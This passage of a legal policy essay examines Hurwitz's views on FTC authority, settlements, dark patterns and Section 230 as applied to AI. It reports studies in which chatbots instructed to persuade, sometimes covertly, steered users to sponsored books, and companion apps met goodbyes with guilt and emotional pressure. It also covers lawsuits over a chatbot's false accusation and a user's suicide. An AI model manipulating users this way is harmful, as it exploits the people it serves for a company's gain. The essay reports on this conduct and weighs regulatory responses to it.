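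The courts then became less willing to defer to agencies. In *Chevron and Administrative Antitrust, Redux* (2023), Hurwitz conceded that he might seem to have written in 2014 "at Chevron's zenith". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied by name on the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Hurwitz thought this doctrine might restrain agencies more effectively than overruling *Chevron* would. He expected the courts to accept cautious steps by the FTC and to reject a sweeping new view of competition law. He also saw the trend as a correction, because he thought judges had earlier given up too much of their responsibility for keeping Congress and the agencies within their proper roles.

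In June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. *After Chevron*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that judges must now use independent judgment about what a statute means. Hurwitz's articles came out before the decision, so applying them to AI after *Loper Bright* is an inference.

The change may be small for the FTC, because most of its lawsuits depend more on facts than on the meaning of a statute. Axios' *The impact on agencies and AI regulation* (2024) cited a person familiar with the agency who said it had never used a *Chevron* argument in litigation. That seems to be wrong, because Hurwitz's 2023 article cites FTC briefs that used such arguments, including one in a data-security case.

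Other agencies could find it harder to apply old statutes to AI. Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided that a chatbot is a "consumer product" under its 1972 statute, which defines the term as an "article" made for consumers. Before 2024, a judge who found "article" ambiguous would have asked only whether the commission's reading was reasonable. Now the judge would decide which reading is best, and the commission could only try to persuade the judge to adopt its own. A rule requiring a license for every chatbot would probably also fail under the major questions doctrine.

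*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for agencies to correct themselves. Under *Chevron*, an agency could adopt one reading of an ambiguous statute, see how it worked and switch to another. It could even replace a court's earlier reading. Now, once a court has decided what a statute means, the agency is bound by that reading until a court or Congress changes it. This is an odd result for someone who wants agencies to learn, although Hurwitz could reply that agencies used to switch more often for political reasons than because of new evidence.

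Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, and an article in ProMarket argues that *Loper Bright* leaves the FCC plenty of it. Agencies can also act in small steps. *Pigou's Plumber* presents discovery as a way to resolve tensions in the major questions doctrine, and limited trials might be one way to do this. A court is less likely to find a major question in a two-year trial with a few companies than in a permanent rule for a whole industry.

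Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that agencies had become too hard to oversee, but argues that the Supreme Court has weakened them just as advanced AI and other new risks demand more expertise. He points to *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, which ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. That decision may matter more for a discovery process than *Loper Bright*, because officials whom the president can fire will find it hard to report that a rule the president favors has failed.

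### Settlements as a kind of law

The FTC makes much of its policy by bringing cases. The United States has no general data-security law, so the agency has regulated data security through its power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a separate part of Section 5. By 2015 it had brought more than 100 such cases, and nearly all had ended in consent orders, settlements that bind one company. The FTC called the result a common law of data security, but Hurwitz (2015) objected in *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity* that common law "is not just suing people!"

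Hurwitz argued that common law is a useful by-product of disputes. Opposing parties bring close cases to a neutral judge, who hears many of them, and everyone else can learn from the decisions. A settlement, by contrast, shows only that the parties agreed to end their dispute. If a consent order would cost a company $2 million and a legal defense would cost $5 million, the company will settle even if it is certain to win. Another company that reads the order will learn what the FTC was able to get, which may be quite different from what the law requires.

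The FTC can also hear a case itself before any court does. Hurwitz noted in 2014 that for 19 years the commissioners had upheld every complaint their staff brought. He thought companies therefore had little reason to defend even innocent conduct, and that many accepted 20 years of oversight instead.

Solove and Hartzog took a much more favorable view of the FTC's privacy settlements in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). They argued that the agency had turned accepted norms and good practices into standards so specific that they resembled rules. If so, a lawyer who reads the settlements can give a company useful advice about what to avoid. This answers the complaint that companies get no notice fairly well. It answers the complaint about the quality of the standards less well, because a detailed standard can still be bad if nobody had a reason to challenge it.

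Two companies did fight, with mixed results for both sides. After Russian hackers stole customers' card details from the hotel company Wyndham, the FTC sued, and Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this defense. The judges said that because a court would be interpreting the statute itself, it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. They relied partly on an FTC guidebook and the agency's earlier complaints against other companies. But they agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for working out specific requirements, which is close to Hurwitz's view.

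In AI cases, companies may now get less warning of what the law requires. Courts have demanded clearer notice when an agency asks them to defer to its interpretation than when they interpret the statute themselves. After *Loper Bright*, judges interpret every statute for themselves, so the less demanding notice standard under which Wyndham lost might apply more often. Courts need not accept that inference, but it suggests that the end of deference will not always help the companies that wanted it.

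The other company was LabMD, a small medical laboratory. According to *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, a 2018 appeals court decision, the FTC's own administrative judge dismissed the case because the staff hadn't proved that substantial injury had occurred or was likely. The commissioners reversed his decision. The appeals court then threw out their order, which required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what that involved. In 2019 the FTC's chairman asked Congress for power to write clear data-security rules, and the agency said it was making its orders more specific.

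*LabMD* is good evidence for Hurwitz, since one contested case exposed a fault that dozens of settlements had not. But it also shows the risk of relying on courts to correct agencies. LabMD spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lawyers and went out of business, and few companies will want to fight an agency as it did.

Hurwitz's preferred alternative was insurance. Insurers see many claims, so they can learn which precautions work and charge careless companies more. This could work for ordinary AI errors once insurers have enough claims to study, but it would be much less reliable for a catastrophe that has never happened.

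### The Rytr case

The dispute over settlements already extends to AI. In September 2024, the FTC announced actions against five companies as part of Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. One of them, Rytr, sold an AI writing tool with a feature for producing testimonials and reviews. The FTC's theory was partly that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive. It did not say that Rytr had posted fake reviews itself.

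Rytr settled without admitting liability. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC's order barred Rytr from offering any AI service capable of generating consumer reviews. Almost any general chatbot can write a review, so the order stopped Rytr from selling something its competitors could still sell.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its consent order against the AI company Rytr. It said the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the two Republicans who made the decision were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission. Rytr agreed to the change, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

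Hurwitz criticized FTC settlements long before this case, but his criticisms apply well to it. A company that took the 2024 order as a statement of the law might have withdrawn a similar product, then learned 15 months later that the FTC no longer thought Rytr had done anything illegal. No court ruled on either position. A future commission could return to the earlier theory, so developers still have little guidance on when they are responsible for fake reviews their customers write.

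The FTC reviewed its Rytr order because the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told it to look for past orders that burdened AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the commissioners found the order had brought consumers no benefit and dropped it. The reversal resembles regulation as a discovery process, but to learn from the case, the FTC would have had to say in 2024 what evidence would count against the order, and then collect it. Even that might not have helped much, since one small company's effect on the number of fake reviews was probably too small to measure.

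### Discretion, preemption and experiments

In 2014, Hurwitz wanted the FTC to have less discretion, but by 2020 he was proposing that agencies test and revise rules on subjects they don't understand. He and Manne acknowledge that this lets agencies regulate more subjects, but argue that an agency would have less freedom in how it regulates them because it would have to say in advance what would prove it wrong.

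This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two positions. Much of Hurwitz's complaint in 2014 was that the FTC used a vague power without explaining itself. He suggested, as one remedy, that a settlement based on a new reading of Section 5 should become unenforceable unless the FTC adopted a formal rule within a fixed time, such as 18 months. But someone has to make an agency keep its commitments. After *Loper Bright*, agencies can't rely on old statutes to give them the power to experiment, and after *Slaughter* the president can pressure them to ignore the results. A serious discovery process for AI would therefore probably need a new law, which is a problem for the view that existing law is enough.

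ICLE's call for Congress to preempt state and local laws on AI models is harder to reconcile with discovery, because it could end some useful natural experiments. For example, New York City's rule on bias audits lets researchers compare employers there with similar employers elsewhere. ICLE's proposal might preempt that rule, because it covers model validation and a bias audit is arguably a form of validation.

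ICLE could reply that most state laws are poor experiments. Legislators seldom say what result they expect, collect data before the law takes effect, or set a date to review it. State rules on training AI models also leave no unaffected group for comparison because in practice they bind the whole country, which is a good reason for Congress to preempt them. For laws on how employers, doctors or landlords use AI, the discovery argument favors letting states keep legislating and paying someone to measure the results.

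## Manipulative design and liability for what platforms and AI systems say

Manipulative design is a good test of Hurwitz's confidence in existing law, because the FTC already has broad power over deception and has used it against Amazon. Hurwitz testified on the subject to a House subcommittee in January 2020 and published a longer version that October as *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (Hurwitz, 2020). He argued that the FTC should try its existing powers before Congress wrote new rules. The article is about websites and shops, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

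### The same design can help or mislead

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces designed to trick people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't. Hurwitz starts from a wider definition, "using design to prompt desired (not necessarily desirable) behavior", which also covers candy beside a supermarket checkout. The wide definition makes his case easier, because a ban on everything that prompts behavior would catch useful designs that a ban on tricks might not.

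Hurwitz's examples are more persuasive than his definition. He objects to countdown timers that give a false deadline for an offer. But an email about a forgotten shopping cart annoys some customers and helps others finish a purchase they wanted. NPR, the public radio network, prefers $10 a month from a listener to a single payment of $120, because many people never get around to canceling. Hurwitz notes with some irony that people call this deceptive only when software companies do it.

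The effects of a design are also hard to predict. When the British government tested several messages to encourage organ donation, the one with a photograph reduced registrations. Hurwitz infers that regulators who redesign interfaces will make similar mistakes, and that even a better layout can confuse people who know the old one. But he exaggerates how fast the difficulty grows when he writes that doubling a system's parts from five to ten may multiply the possible interactions by over 30,000. That is the growth in the number of ways to order the parts (10!/5! = 30,240). The number of pairs that could interact rises only from 10 to 45. He argues more convincingly that companies can correct a bad design faster than regulators can correct a bad rule.

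Hurwitz would therefore leave most design to competition, professional norms and browsers, which now block pop-up windows but let users allow the useful ones. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) provide some support for remedies in the browser. They used a browser extension to vary the requests people saw for consent to data collection, and concluded that a single choice in the browser would leave people better off than a separate choice on every site, mainly because it saves time. But a website that earns money from data may ignore the browser's signal unless a law requires it to comply.

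Hurwitz relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act to address harmful designs. It lets the agency act against a practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. If that weren't enough, he would accept FTC rules against specific practices, or regular FTC reports to Congress on harmful practices the agency couldn't address. He also suggested that companies record their reasons for a design when they choose it, so they could later show they had customers' interests in mind.

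### Small losses, many customers

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told a representative sample of American consumers that they now had an identity-theft protection plan, then randomly varied how hard it was to decline. People who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to keep the plan as the control group, and people who faced aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Hurwitz cited an early version of this experiment but wrote that people were "228% to 371% more likely" to buy. They were actually about 2.3 to 3.7 times as likely, so he overstated evidence against his own position.

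The finding on backlash is more damaging to Hurwitz's case. Aggressive dark patterns angered consumers, but mild ones didn't, even though they more than doubled enrollment. Customers punish a company only for what they notice and resent, so competition may push companies toward mild manipulation instead of honest design. Less educated people were also significantly more susceptible to the mild versions.

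Hurwitz suggested that dark patterns work best where they can do the least harm. He cited research finding that mortgage disclosure rules had little effect on borrowing. That research suggests that clearer information may not help borrowers, but it doesn't show that manipulation can't hurt them. Small losses also add up. By Hurwitz's own principle of asking about the denominator, a trick that costs 30 million people $40 each is a $1.2 billion problem.

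Luguri and Strahilevitz agree with Hurwitz that many dark patterns already seem to be illegal. For the rest, they would add a numerical test based on the same randomized comparisons that companies use to choose designs. If 10% of visitors buy a plan from a neutral page and 25% buy it from the suspect page, then 15 of every 25 buyers on the suspect page bought because of the design. Such a test measures influence well, but influence can be good. Automatic enrollment in workplace pensions, one of Hurwitz's examples, greatly increases saving, yet it would fail a test based on influence alone.

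Gunawan, Hartzog and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design*, propose a test that could fill this gap. The test is whether a company is using design to benefit itself at the expense of a vulnerable user. A rule that required both a large measured effect and this kind of self-dealing would spare most pension plans and cart reminders and address much of Hurwitz's worry about broad bans. Officials would still have to decide when a design works at the user's expense.

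### Amazon Prime

In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that its checkout pages led people to subscribe to Prime without meaning to and that canceling took four pages and six clicks. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days into the trial on the other claims, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1.5 billion was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each.

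The FTC won a very large settlement from Amazon over dark patterns without any new statute, which at first seems to vindicate Hurwitz. But the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, a narrow statute on online sales. It requires companies that sell subscriptions to disclose the terms first, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. It also lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone does not.

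Section 5 became weaker soon after Hurwitz wrote. In April 2021, the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual method of seeking refunds directly in federal court. Unless a more specific rule or statute applies, the agency must now win an administrative order first. It must then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, a standard that few cases about confusing buttons would meet.

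In October 2024 the FTC also adopted the kind of rule Hurwitz had recommended, requiring companies to make canceling subscriptions as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and alternatives. Hurwitz had written that if the FTC's authority proved inadequate, its failure would give Congress useful information. The Amazon case and the failed rule suggest that a narrow statute with penalties works better than a general ban on deception, which is consistent with his fallback position but not with much confidence in Section 5.

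### When the salesperson is a chatbot

The 2010 statute doesn't help when a chatbot recommends a product because somebody paid for the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested such recommendations with 2,012 people who often read e-books, each of whom chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

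| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a very large effect, which the labels did not significantly reduce. This is a serious problem for a policy that relies on deception law. The FTC has a good case if a company hides that it was paid, but once the company adds a label, most of the influence remains even though the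 deception is mostly gone.

The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, but then it must show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Injury would be hard to prove here. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 in place of the book, people whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. The share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points after they learned what the chatbot had been doing. Hurwitz could fairly say that a technique can be powerful without doing much harm. The result might be different for a loan or a medical treatment, where a bad choice does far more harm and people may not discover the mistake for years.

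Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, provide better evidence of conflict between company and user. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. The apps answered 37% of these farewells with guilt, teasing hints or other emotional pressure. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

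The same replies made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, which is the market check Hurwitz expects. But De Freitas and colleagues found that needy or coercive language provoked the strongest reactions. A company could drop that language and keep a line such as "before you go, there's something I want to tell you". As with mild dark patterns on websites, competition may remove the most irritating manipulation first and leave the rest.

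### A duty to moderate

Liability for online content depends mostly on Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. In their 2025 conversation, Hurwitz told Frazier and colleagues that many people think Congress "missed the boat" on the internet by giving companies this immunity, and that their regret makes legislators rush to do something about AI. He did not say whether he shared that opinion.

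Hurwitz's own proposal for Section 230 is surprisingly interventionist. In *Noisy Speech Externalities* (2023), reprinted in the book *Media and Society After Technological Disruption* (2024), he argued that platforms should keep their liability protection only if they use "reasonable best-available technology" to moderate content. He thinks that on a crowded platform even good speech can make other speech harder to hear, much as a factory's smoke harms people who buy nothing from it. More speech, the usual American answer to bad speech, may therefore not help.

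Hurwitz takes the idea from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory. He gives no formula, but the standard one for a channel with random noise is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the most information the channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth, and S and N are the strengths of the signal and the noise. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, a signal of 15 and noise of 1, the capacity is 1,000 × log₂ 16, or 4,000 bits per second. If other people's conversations raise the noise to 5, the capacity falls to 1,000 × log₂ 4, or 2,000 bits per second. A speaker can restore it by talking five times as loudly, but that adds to the noise for everyone else.

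Hurwitz goes further and claims that exceeding a channel's capacity reduces that capacity. That claim isn't part of Shannon's theorem. Someone who sends too fast loses the excess, but with good enough coding the original 4,000 bits can still get through. The harm to others comes from interference, as in the crowded room. Social media also differs from a room because a platform chooses which posts each person sees, so a billion worthless posts do little damage if nobody has to read them. Hurwitz recognizes this, and it is a good reason for his remedy to focus on filtering.

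The remedy is cautious. Courts would judge a platform by the customs of its industry and presume standard methods are good enough. Small platforms would get a safe harbor, and people who brought sham suits would face sanctions. Hurwitz also suggests that anyone wanting to sue might first have to go to a state attorney general. He thinks most platforms already comply, so only those that refuse or neglect to moderate would risk losing their liability shield.

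Relying on custom is the weakest part of the plan. Hurwitz cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios for weather reports, but Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Unlike Hand's reasoning, Hurwitz's presumption would lower the legal standard if the largest platforms all cut back on moderation.

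The plan also faces a constitutional objection that has grown stronger since Hurwitz wrote. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with a platform's editorial choices just to improve the mix of speech. Hurwitz's requirement applies regardless of viewpoint and is tied to a legal benefit, which may help it withstand the objection, but its purpose is close to improving the mix of speech.

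Even so, the chapter shows that Hurwitz accepts regulation when he sees a market failure. He admits that the legal duty he supports here is "no small recommendation".

### Whose words are a chatbot's?

Losing Section 230's protection does not by itself make a company liable, as *Gonzalez v. Google* shows. The family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Section 230 did not cover YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. In May 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide that question because the family seemed to have little or no claim under antiterrorism law even without Section 230. Hurwitz's proposal, published two weeks later, has the same limit. Nobody can sue a platform merely for being noisy, so his condition would matter only where a post also broke some other law, such as defamation law.

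Section 230 may not protect a company from liability for what its chatbot says. The law protects a service from being treated as the speaker of information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the company that runs it is arguably a provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during oral argument in *Gonzalez*. A company could reply that the user's prompt and other people's writing supply the content. That argument is more plausible when the chatbot quotes a web page than when it makes up an accusation of a crime.

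Courts have decided the early cases on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Suits against OpenAI over harm to users were still pending in late 2026, and the Supreme Court had not decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates.

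Hurwitz does not appear to have taken a public position on that question, and his chapter on noisy speech does not discuss generative AI. His general preference for liability over licensing suggests he would let these suits proceed under existing law. But if companies settle the strongest cases, as Character.AI did, courts will set few of the precedents he wants developers to learn from.
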